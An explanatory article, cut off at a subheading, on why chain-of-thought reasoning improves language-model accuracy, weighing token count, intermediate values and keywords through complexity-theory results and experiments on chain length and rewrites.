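# What makes a reasoning chain raise accuracy: token count, intermediate values or keywords

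## What is a reasoning chain, and why might it raise accuracy?

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models solve many problems in mathematics and logic more reliably when they write one than when they answer immediately. Researchers first asked models to write out their steps, and later trained them to do so without being asked. Writing a chain takes time and computing power, and chains from current models can run to thousands of words.

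Researchers disagree about why the chain helps. Some credit its length, since more text gives the model more computation before it must answer. Others credit the partial results that the chain stores, such as a subtotal that a later step needs. Another explanation is that words such as "wait" and "therefore" may steer the model into checking a step or drawing a conclusion. Wang and Reid (2026) note in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* that some developers are building systems that replace readable steps with computation on hidden vectors. These systems can keep the accuracy gain only if it does not depend on what the steps say.

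### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for newcomers. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token using those probabilities.

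A language model produces one token per forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. The software then appends that token to the input and runs the model again to get the next one. A chain of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 forward passes before the answer begins.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in a single pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The result of one pass can enter the bottom layer of the next only when the model writes a token and reads it back.

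### Direct answers, prompted chains and trained chains

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared direct answers, which have no reasoning chain before them, with prompted chains. They placed eight solved problems before each new question, once with only the answers and once with a few sentences of working. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the working raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%, but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model from 3.2% to 1.6%. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a chain.

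Models trained to reason write chains without worked examples in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to train them. DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues tested a later R1 model in *Don't Overthink it* (2025), and its typical chain for a problem from the same competition had about 17,000 tokens.

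### Measuring the gain

The accuracy gain is a difference, usually stated in percentage points:

gain = accuracy with the chain − accuracy of direct answers

The second term is hard to measure because a model may reason in writing even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared answers requested this way with forced answers, for which they wrote the answer's opening words into the model's reply and let it generate at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought raised accuracy on 398 competition problems by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had given long replies to 79% of the requests for a bare answer, so the requested-answer baseline already included much of the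 chain's benefit.

Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed constrained the direct answer. A constrained answer is the closer match to "no chain", though starting the model's reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer. The comparison is also getting harder to run, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

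### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the token-count explanation, any token helps, regardless of its meaning, because it adds a column of hidden states that later positions can use. If so, accuracy should rise with the number of tokens, and meaningless tokens should work about as well as meaningful ones.

A forward pass has limited depth, so a problem with several dependent steps may need more sequential work than one pass can do. The intermediate-value explanation is that writing down a value, such as a subtotal, lets the next pass start from it. If so, rewriting the chain should not lower accuracy as long as the values are preserved, but accuracy should fall when they are missing or wrong. Wang and Reid discuss a broader version of this idea, in which the useful content also includes facts and operations.

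The keyword explanation is that words such as "wait" may make the model more likely to re-examine an earlier step. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where R1 reconsiders earlier text. If these words cause the reconsideration, blocking them should lower accuracy and inserting them should raise it, whereas blocking them should do little harm if they only accompany it.

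The three explanations can all be true at once. A "wait" might lead to a check, the check might correct a subtotal, and the correct subtotal might produce the right answer. The disagreement is about whether removing the extra tokens, the intermediate values or the keywords would eliminate the gain.

### One problem and four altered chains

Consider a short problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? A model might write this chain before answering "3":

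> Four trays of 12 rolls make 48 rolls. The baker sells 30, so 18 rolls are left. Wait, the question asks for bags, not rolls. Therefore divide the 18 rolls by 6.

The intermediate values are 48 and 18, and the keywords are "so", "wait" and "therefore". In the table below, an altered chain "succeeds" if accuracy stays near that of the original chain and "fails" if it drops to that of a direct answer. A real experiment would use many problems that are hard enough that direct answers are often wrong.

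| Altered chain | Text before the answer | Token count predicts | Intermediate values predict | Keywords predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots of equal length | About 40 dots, one for each token of the chain | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Numbers only | 48, 18 | Mostly fails, because little text is left | Succeeds | Fails |
| Keywords removed | Four trays of 12 rolls make 48 rolls. The baker sells 30. 18 rolls are left. The question asks for bags, not rolls. Divide the 18 rolls by 6. | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
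| Same steps in more words | There are four trays with 12 rolls on each of them, which make 48 rolls altogether. Out of all these rolls the baker sells 30, so 18 rolls are still left at the end. Wait, the question asks for the number of bags, not the number of rolls. Therefore divide the 18 rolls that remain by 6. | Does better than the original | No change | No change |

The chain deliberately stops before it states the answer. If the last line contained "3", the model could copy it, and the test would measure copying. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed that this effect can be strong. On 150 commonsense questions, corrupting the final step, which contained the answer, cut accuracy from 82% to 29%. Corrupting the reasoning step just before it had no measurable effect.

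Deleting a keyword such as "wait" from a finished chain doesn't fairly test its effect, because any effect it had on the text that followed, such as the sentence about bags, remains. A fair test has to block the word while the model is still writing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) did this by lowering the probability of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "however" and a few similar expressions at every step.

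Wei and colleagues ran early versions of several of these tests on the largest LaMDA model by changing the worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy was 6.5% when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they included chains. Replacing the chains with dots gave 6.4%, replacing them with equations gave 5.4%, and using deliberately concise chains gave 11.1%. On MAWPS, a set of easier word problems, equations alone produced about half of the gain from full chains, and concise chains produced all of it.

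These results are evidence against the token count explanation, but weaker evidence than they seem. The number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation, not the length of the chain, and the model had not been trained to use dots. The failure of equations on hard problems also doesn't show that intermediate values are useless, because the model has to translate the whole story into an equation at once. In one example, a player scores 4 points and then 25% more. The model wrote a wrong equation for this story, but with a full chain it first worked out that the second score was 5.

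All such tests have a weakness, because they give the model text it would not have generated. Wang and Reid checked 335 wordier rewrites of chains against the model's own predictions, and every one failed at the first token. So when altering a chain lowers accuracy, the drop may come from the unfamiliar text as well as from what was removed.

### Why ordinary chains cannot separate the explanations

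Token count, intermediate values and keywords rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects by simply comparing the accuracy of unaltered chains. If the baker had two more kinds of bread and gave a discount on one, the chain would need more subtotals and more sentences to state them, with more places for "so" and "wait".

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. In *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of logical problems with images, output length rose steadily with difficulty, by up to 5,000 tokens for OpenAI's o4-mini. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote more reasoning tokens on the items that took people longer, even after correcting for question length. The quantities also change together during training. While R1-Zero's accuracy rose, its chains lengthened and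 its use of "wait" increased suddenly, so it is unclear from the training curves which change produced the improvement.

The correlation between length and accuracy can change sign depending on how the data are grouped. In *MME-Reasoning*, models with longer outputs tended to score higher. Hassid and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and found the opposite pattern among answers to the same question. On competition mathematics, the R1 model's shortest chains were correct 83.3% of the time and its longest 58.9%. The extra length need not have caused the errors. Wang and Reid point out that a model tends to write longest on the attempts that are going badly, and this alone yields a negative correlation.

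Chain length also can't be used to control for problem difficulty in this comparison. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) examined models that solve mazes and found that chain length followed maze complexity only when the test mazes resembled the training mazes. The relation vanished as the two grew apart. The comparison therefore needs an intervention that changes a single ingredient of the chain while the problem stays the same.

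### Tokens as state

The alterations to the chains above rely on how a person reads them, with "48" as the number 48 and "wait" as a call to reconsider. The model may use these tokens differently. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, distinguish the reasoning tokens, the symbols the model takes as input, from the reasoning text, the meaning an English reader finds in them.

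Their account treats the tokens as the state of a computation. Let S₀ be the question and let M be one forward pass together with the choice of the next token. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "append". Each pass starts from the token sequence and nothing else. Software does keep earlier hidden states in memory to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the situation to that of a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add a single word. Such a person would write down results that are needed later, would do some of the work mentally without recording it, and might use private abbreviations.

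The steps in a reasoning chain could help produce the right answer even if they are false when read literally. For example, a program can compute each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) from the ones before it. A second program could add 10 to each number when writing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would work equally well, but anyone who took its output literally would be wrong about every number.

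Deleting the visible numbers from a chain might therefore not delete a value, because the chain could also hold it in a form that no reader recognises. The model might also fail to use a visible value. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which describes a language model as a machine with several separate tapes, reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds that later passes depend on the token history, not on the characters displayed to the user, and may not use all of that history. A fixed row of dots is the same for every question, so it carries no result forward, although each dot still adds hidden states.

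*State over Tokens* is a conceptual framework, and its shifted code illustrates a possibility that nobody has shown to be typical. The paper suggests that models may instead tend to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, because they learn from enormous amounts of human text. Private codes seem more plausible in models like R1-Zero, whose training rewarded the answer and did not constrain the wording of the chain.

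### Tools for finding what helped

Researchers can't tell which part of a chain raised accuracy just by reading it, so they test the chain step by step or look inside the model. In forced answering, they cut the chain at some point and make the model answer immediately. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) closed the chain after every sentence, added a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. If no sentences are kept, this procedure gives a direct answer.

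Resampling lets the model continue the chain instead of forcing it to answer immediately. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) samples many continuations of the same partial chain and estimates its potential as the share that reach the correct answer. The two methods can disagree. If we cut the baker's chain after "18 rolls are left", a forced answer might be 18, while most free continuations would go on to divide by 6.

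Other tools work on hidden states. The logit lens converts a hidden state from a middle layer into the tokens it would predict if the remaining layers did not exist, which shows only what information is present. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another to test whether the information in it affects the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". If a hidden state copied from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the completion to "Paris", that state was enough to switch the answer.

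A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property, such as a subtotal, from a single hidden state. An attention probe first takes a learned weighted average over many token positions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied both linear probes and patching to multi-digit addition. Addition suits these methods because the carries are intermediate values that the experimenter knows in advance. The experimenter can use a probe to test whether a hidden state contains the carry, then use patching to test whether replacing that state changes the digit that depends on the carry.

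## What can extra tokens compute in principle?

Every extra token lets the model do more computation in parallel, but only a token the model chooses can add sequential steps. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, makes this difference precise. It gives strong reasons to doubt that meaningless tokens can do everything meaningful ones can, although some of those reasons rest on unproved conjectures.

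### Counting the steps

Define the depth of a hidden state as the largest number of layers that any information in it has passed through. In a model with L layers, the state at position i after layer l draws on states after layer l − 1, at position i or earlier. Its depth is therefore

depth(i, l) = 1 + the largest depth(j, l − 1) for any j ≤ i

If the text is fixed in advance, every position in a model with L layers starts at depth 0, and the last layer is at depth L no matter how many positions there are. A 4-layer model that reads a question and ten dots has ten more positions to compute in, but its depth is still 4.

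Tokens that the model chooses add depth because the model picks each one using the output of the last layer. In a model with L layers, the first chosen token enters the first layer at depth L and the second at 2L. After T chosen tokens, the answer comes at depth (T + 1)L, which is 44 for ten tokens and 4 layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as a reset, since each written result can then go through all the layers.

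A token carries little information back to the first layer. A hidden state holds thousands of numbers, while a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits. Later positions can also read earlier hidden states directly, but only in layers above the one that produced them, so a result from the last layer can be passed on only as a token. Identical dots convey no information, so they leave the extra depth unused.

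### A serial task: rearranging cards

Lay out five cards in the order A B C D E and follow four instructions.

| Instruction | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the first three cards | A B E C D |
| Move the last card to the front | D A B E C |

A model that writes down each row needs only the previous row and one instruction to produce the next, so each step is easy. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 rows.

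A model that answers directly can save some rounds by merging neighbouring instructions. The first two together always put the cards in the order fifth, second, first, third, fourth. The last two put them in the order fifth, third, second, first, fourth. The model could work out both merged instructions at the same time and then merge those, so four instructions take two rounds, eight take three and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than any network that works this way can complete.

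Mathematicians call this task composing permutations. For five or more cards, every known method with a fixed number of rounds needs an enormous network. Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 is easier because their order doesn't matter, so a network can count how often each number occurs.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both tasks. On permutations of five objects, models without a chain usually scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five. Models with a chain solved the task. The researchers also trained models to predict the running arrangement at each instruction's position, without feeding the predictions back in. These models were trained on the same intermediate values as the chain models, but they did not solve the permutation task well. The extra training signal in a chain therefore does not explain the gain on this task.

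He and colleagues found that performance depends on depth, as the merging argument predicts. They trained models, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. Without a chain, accuracy stayed high up to a certain list length and then collapsed, and that length increased with the number of layers. Models that wrote one step per permutation solved lists of every length, but models trained to write fewer steps failed.

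### A parallel task: common divisors

Euclid's method uses repeated division to find that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 30 is 6. Dividing 48 by 30 leaves a remainder of 18, dividing 30 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0. The method is serial because each division needs the remainder from the one before.

A cruder method, which can run in parallel, is to test every number from 1 to 30 and keep the largest that divides both 48 and 30. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 pass, so the answer is 6. No test depends on the result of another, so a model that reads 30 dots after the question could in principle run one test at each dot. The dots are identical, but the model could use their positions to assign a different number to each. At the position where it produces the answer, it would then have to pick the largest number that passed.

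The parallel method is fast, but it can require many dots. It may need 999 for two three-digit numbers and nearly 10²⁰ for two 20-digit numbers, whereas Euclid's method never takes more than 100 divisions for numbers of that size.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a broader family of problems suited to filler tokens, in which the task is to determine whether some combination of items has a certain property, such as whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. With one filler token for each combination, ten items taken three at a time need at most 1,000 tokens. Filler does not suit what the paper calls instance-adaptive computation, where the result of one step determines what the next step should be, as it does in much ordinary reasoning.

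### The class TC0

Complexity theorists describe parallel work with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that output 0 or 1. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a polynomial number of gates. Polynomial means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 is like the set of problems that a large team can solve in a fixed number of rounds by working in parallel. It includes multiplication and division.

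A forward pass also stays within TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, most of which replace each part of a network layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. Because the number of network layers is fixed, the combined circuit has fixed depth too. Attention needs the MAJORITY gates because it averages over many positions. The result assumes that the model stores numbers with roughly log n bits, which theorists call logarithmic precision. Li and colleagues proved that a forward pass stays within AC0, a smaller class without MAJORITY gates, if the number of bits stays constant as the input grows.

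Pfau and colleagues explain that adding filler tokens doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside TC0. Suppose a circuit with m² gates can reproduce a forward pass over m tokens. If we add n² dots to a question of n tokens, the input length becomes n + n², and the circuit needs roughly n⁴ gates instead of n². The number of gates is still polynomial in n, and the depth has not changed. The same holds for any polynomial number of dots.

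Filler can still make a model more powerful within that limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0, and no others. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that a constant-precision transformer can solve every problem in AC0 if it has enough filler. Their construction uses the filler positions as the gates and wires of a circuit. The same model can't solve all of AC0 without filler, because circuits of one fixed polynomial size can reproduce it and some AC0 problems need larger circuits.

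A model can also do more serial computation without writing any text, by running the same layers several times before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that, under standard conjectures, transformers can solve problems outside TC0 if they use filler tokens and repeat layers a number of times that grows with log n. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary because filler enlarges the workspace and repetition increases sequential depth.

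### What chains of different lengths add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how the length of its reasoning chain grows with the input.

A chain of logarithmic length has about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a chain could only slightly expand what a transformer can compute, and they knew of no problem on which it helped. Li and colleagues then proved that, under a common way of rounding numbers, a transformer with such a chain stays within TC0. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of 10 tokens, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one whose every token matches what the model would have written. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number remains polynomial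 in the input length.

Chains of linear length, with a number of tokens proportional to n, are enough for the card task and any other task that updates a fixed amount of memory after each symbol. Chains of polynomial length are enough for exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proofs work by simulation. Li and colleagues use one token for each gate of a circuit. The model looks up the two values that the gate needs, combines them and writes the result, so a chain of T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. Every token in this construction is an intermediate value rather than a keyword. Merrill and Sabharwal instead use one token for each step of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer finds the symbol under the machine's head by looking up what the machine wrote the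 last time its head was in the same place.

| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can solve | More than direct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC0 | Proved at constant precision |
| Chain of logarithmic length | Nothing outside TC0 | No way out of TC0, proved |
| Chain of linear length | The card task and all others with fixed memory | Proved at constant precision, conjectured at logarithmic precision |
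| Chain of polynomial length | Exactly P | Proved at constant precision, conjectured at logarithmic precision |

At constant precision, a chain certainly adds power, because theorists proved decades ago that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, a problem that is easy with a linear chain. At logarithmic precision, the argument depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with log n and each gate has at most two inputs. Composing permutations of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, because a shallow circuit for it would yield shallow circuits for all the others. If the two classes were equal, some fixed-depth network could compose these permutations without a chain.

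Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but a proof seems distant. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even the weaker claim that TC0 differs from P as open. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

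### A bound for models that already exist

These theorems concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights. In contrast, He and colleagues proved bounds that hold for every transformer, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given size can reach. If an experimenter replaces a finished chain with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as dots, accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling.

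Suppose a model scores 90% with its chain on a task where accuracy with dots can't exceed 40%. Replacing the chain with dots must then lower its accuracy by at least 50 points. A related theorem limits how well a shallow procedure can imitate the chains themselves. The distance between its distribution of chains and the original must be at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

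The ceiling on accuracy is hard to find. For one permutation task, He and colleagues put it at the accuracy of guessing. At logarithmic precision, this result must depend on a conjecture, because an unconditional proof would also show that TC0 differs from NC1. For competition mathematics, where developers most often use long chains, the ceiling is unknown.

### How short can a chain be?

Parity is whether a string such as 10110 has an odd or even number of 1s. A chain can record the parity so far after each digit (odd, odd, even, odd, odd), using one token per digit. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved without relying on any unproven conjecture that, in their model, the length of a parity chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

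In that model, each attention head reads from exactly one position. The proof fixes some input digits so that every head attends to them, leaving the other digits with little influence. If the chain is short compared with the input, fixing a few more digits determines every token in the chain, and therefore the answer, while many digits are still free. But changing any free digit changes the parity, so a chain that short must give the wrong answer for some inputs.

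Amiri and colleagues also proved that the chain must grow at least linearly with the input for finding a median and for computing the middle digit of a product. For multiplication, they constructed a chain whose length grows as N log N for N-digit numbers, while the school method needs about N² steps. A chain can therefore be much shorter than the obvious one, but it still has a minimum length. In their parity experiments, small models still succeeded when the chain recorded only every second or third result, but failed when it skipped many more.

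Amiri and colleagues also proved that a chain of dots for parity would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that polynomially many dots are enough for all of TC0, which includes parity. The results are compatible because Merrill and Sabharwal let an attention head average over many positions, which allows it to count, and Amiri and colleagues do not. Attention in real models can spread over many positions or concentrate on one, so neither theorem settles what those models can do. Small models trained on parity with dots have given mixed results.

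### What the theorems leave open

Parity also shows that a gain from a chain does not prove a problem is serial. A single pass can compute parity in principle, but transformers are hard to train to do so on long inputs unless they write a chain. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to how training works. Because every digit affects the answer, small changes to the weights that solve the problem ruin the result. A chain breaks the problem into steps that are easier to learn because each depends on only a few tokens.

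The theorems also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to any fixed length, a large enough shallow circuit can store every answer in a table. The baker's problem needs only three dependent operations, fewer than the dozens of layers in a typical large model. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect a direct answer to this problem to fail. If it does fail, the cause may be what the model has learned rather than a lack of depth.

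The theory also cannot identify which method a trained model uses. If a model correctly gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 30, it may have used Euclid's algorithm, tested candidates in parallel or recalled the answer from its training data. The theory cannot show whether a particular chain is longer than necessary either. Its lower bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each length and ignore constant factors, so they do not rule out that a 17,000-token chain could have been 500 tokens long.

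## Does a longer chain help when its reasoning stays the same?

To test whether length alone helps, researchers need two chains that express the same reasoning in different numbers of words. Most of the apparent effect of length disappears in such comparisons, and the rest depends on the content of the extra words.

### Early evidence for longer chains

In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to lengthen the reasoning chains in worked examples. GPT-4 added up to five kinds of step to each chain: explaining a word, rereading the question, summarising the state so far, writing an equation and checking the answer. GPT-3.5 then answered new questions with these examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.1% with handwritten examples and from 65.8% to 78.8% with automatically generated ones. Across eight datasets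 and both kinds of example, accuracy rose in 13 of 16 comparisons.

The researchers then put one error into each example. In one, they changed "10 + 38 = 48" to "10 + 8 = 48". These errors did little harm on arithmetic but more on coin-flip puzzles. Jin and colleagues concluded that a chain's length matters more than its accuracy.

The design can't support that conclusion, because it changes more than length. An equation or a check is new reasoning even if it adds no new facts. If we added the line "Check: 3 bags of 6 make 18 rolls" to the baker's chain, the model would have another chance to catch a mistake. Wang and Reid add that new examples change the whole range of chains a model tends to write, not just the number of tokens. The reported gains are also somewhat inflated, because Jin and colleagues used whichever number of added steps worked best on each dataset.

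The test with errors is weak because the line after "10 + 8 = 48" gave the correct sum, so the example still showed the right method. The error was also in an example rather than in the chain for the question being tested. When Wang and Reid put a wrong step into the chain for the question itself, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points in every model they tested.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) offers a better argument for length. It compared prompts that asked for chains in different styles, including bullet points, Chinese, text without spaces and numbers only. Almost all the prompts fell on a single curve relating length to accuracy, regardless of style, though the paper limits this claim to reasonably informative chains. It also describes a token threshold above which nearly every prompt gets a question right and below which the prompts fail. But the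 same threshold would appear if a question required certain intermediate values, since a model needs a minimum number of tokens to write them down.

### Why wrong answers tend to have longer chains

In ordinary data from reasoning models, however, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that incorrect responses are significantly longer than correct ones. This is partly because hard questions produce both longer chains and more errors, but the link also holds among chains for the same question.

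Hassid and colleagues found the largest accuracy gap between shortest and longest chains in LN-Super-49B, a reasoning model from Nvidia. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, its shortest chain for each question was correct 63.4% of the time and its longest 28.9%. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 chains per question from each of ten models. To compare only attempts at the same question, they subtracted each question's average length and accuracy before correlating the two. For most models, shorter chains were still more accurate, especially on hard mathematics questions.

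If models write the most when an attempt is going badly, as Wang and Reid suggest, such a gap can arise even if length itself doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose a model finds a good approach in six attempts out of ten, writes about 500 tokens each time and is right 90% of the time. In the other four, it starts badly, begins again, writes 2,000 tokens and is right half the time. The long chains are 40 points less accurate than the short ones, but expressing the same steps in half as many words might not change the model's accuracy.

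Feng and colleagues found evidence for this account. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The fraction of steps in these attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did. They then took 240 chains that ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed attempt, and let the model continue with or without that attempt in its context. Removing the attempt raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. For DeepSeek R1, removing the last failed attempt raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8%, and replacing it with a short summary raised accuracy to 22.6%.

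Failed attempts therefore cause some of the errors they accompany. The size of the effect applies only to chains that had already gone wrong, and removing abandoned attempts from successful chains may help less. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark of long reasoning tasks, failed chains often move from one wrong result to another, return to a rejected result, and repeat similar checks without making progress.

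### Pairs of chains with the same plan

Wang and Reid dealt with the problem of good and bad attempts by comparing only chains that take the same approach. They sampled many chains from each of 25 models on the same questions. From these they selected pairs in which both chains followed the same plan but one had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. The models had written both chains themselves, so neither contained unfamiliar text. The quantity of interest is

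Δ = accuracy of the longer chains − accuracy of the shorter chains

A language model judged whether two chains shared a plan, with the numbers hidden so that an arithmetic slip in one chain would not disqualify the pair. Requiring identical numbers would have excluded many of the errors the study had to count. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both chains performed the same operations in the same order of dependence. The main benchmark, MATH-500, has 500 competition problems that are often symbolic, so the program could not check them and the judge decided alone. Wang and Reid therefore repeated the judging on 6,065 pairs with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives Δ on MATH-500 in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

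| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The second row covers models that other developers trained, such as Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and GPT-OSS. Using at least 50% more tokens made almost no difference to their accuracy. In the raw samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, but the correlation disappeared among samples with the same plan. Most of the apparent harm from long chains therefore came from attempts that followed a different, less successful plan.

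The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on chains from R1. They gain slightly on both benchmarks. Models that other groups trained from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, gained nothing. Wang and Reid conclude that the effect is specific to DeepSeek's released weights. Some models without reasoning training also gained on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

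To find out what the extra tokens did, Wang and Reid had a language model label the additional text in each longer chain without telling it which chain was correct. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when the longer chain was correct than when it was wrong. Checks were more common when it was correct, both in the DeepSeek models and in the other reasoning models. A second labeller and two analyses of word frequency gave results in the same direction.

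This last result is a correlation. Checking may correct a wrong answer, but a model may also be more likely to check work that has gone well. The other reasoning models gained nothing on average, so losses elsewhere must have offset any benefit from their checks.

The near-zero result is strong evidence against the idea that any extra token helps. But even the shorter chains may contain enough tokens for the computation the model needs, which would hide any benefit from the first few hundred. The study also discards pairs with different plans, so it doesn't test whether a model needs extra tokens to find a good plan.

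### Rewrites with the same calculations

In a second study, Wang and Reid controlled the content more tightly by rewriting chains. They tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2-7B on eight benchmarks. For each question, they took a chain from the model and had either the same model or a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, rewrite it in concise and wordy versions. They then gave the original model the question, one version of the chain and the words "The answer is", and it completed the sentence.

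To check that two versions contained the same reasoning, Wang and Reid turned each chain of arithmetic into a graph. Each node is a calculation, and each arrow shows that one calculation uses the result of another. The baker's chain gives

4 × 12 = 48 → 48 − 30 = 18 → 18 ÷ 6 = 3

A rewrite matches if it has the same nodes and arrows, regardless of how many words it uses. A rewrite that began with the step "30 rolls fill 2.5 trays" would have a different graph, even if it also ended with 3 bags.

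Wang and Reid also hid the numbers in the chain before the model answered, while leaving those in the question visible. Otherwise the model could simply copy the result. The two versions of the baker's chain might then look like this:

> **Concise:** [number] × [number] = [number]. [number] − [number] = [number]. [number] ÷ [number] = [number].
>
> **Wordy:** The baker makes [number] trays with [number] rolls on each, which gives [number] rolls. After selling [number] rolls, the baker has [number] left and packs them in bags of [number], which fills [number] bags.

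The wordy versions usually scored slightly higher, typically by 1 to 4 points. Wang and Reid count a gain in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but they include any combination with a positive estimate under at least one of two validators, the methods that decide which rewrites are equivalent. Both validators apply to 20 combinations, and only one applies to the other 12. If every true effect were zero and the estimates were independent coin flips, about 21 combinations would still count as gains, so the count of 25 is less impressive than it sounds. Several individual gains are nevertheless too large to be chance.

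#### Why the two validators disagree

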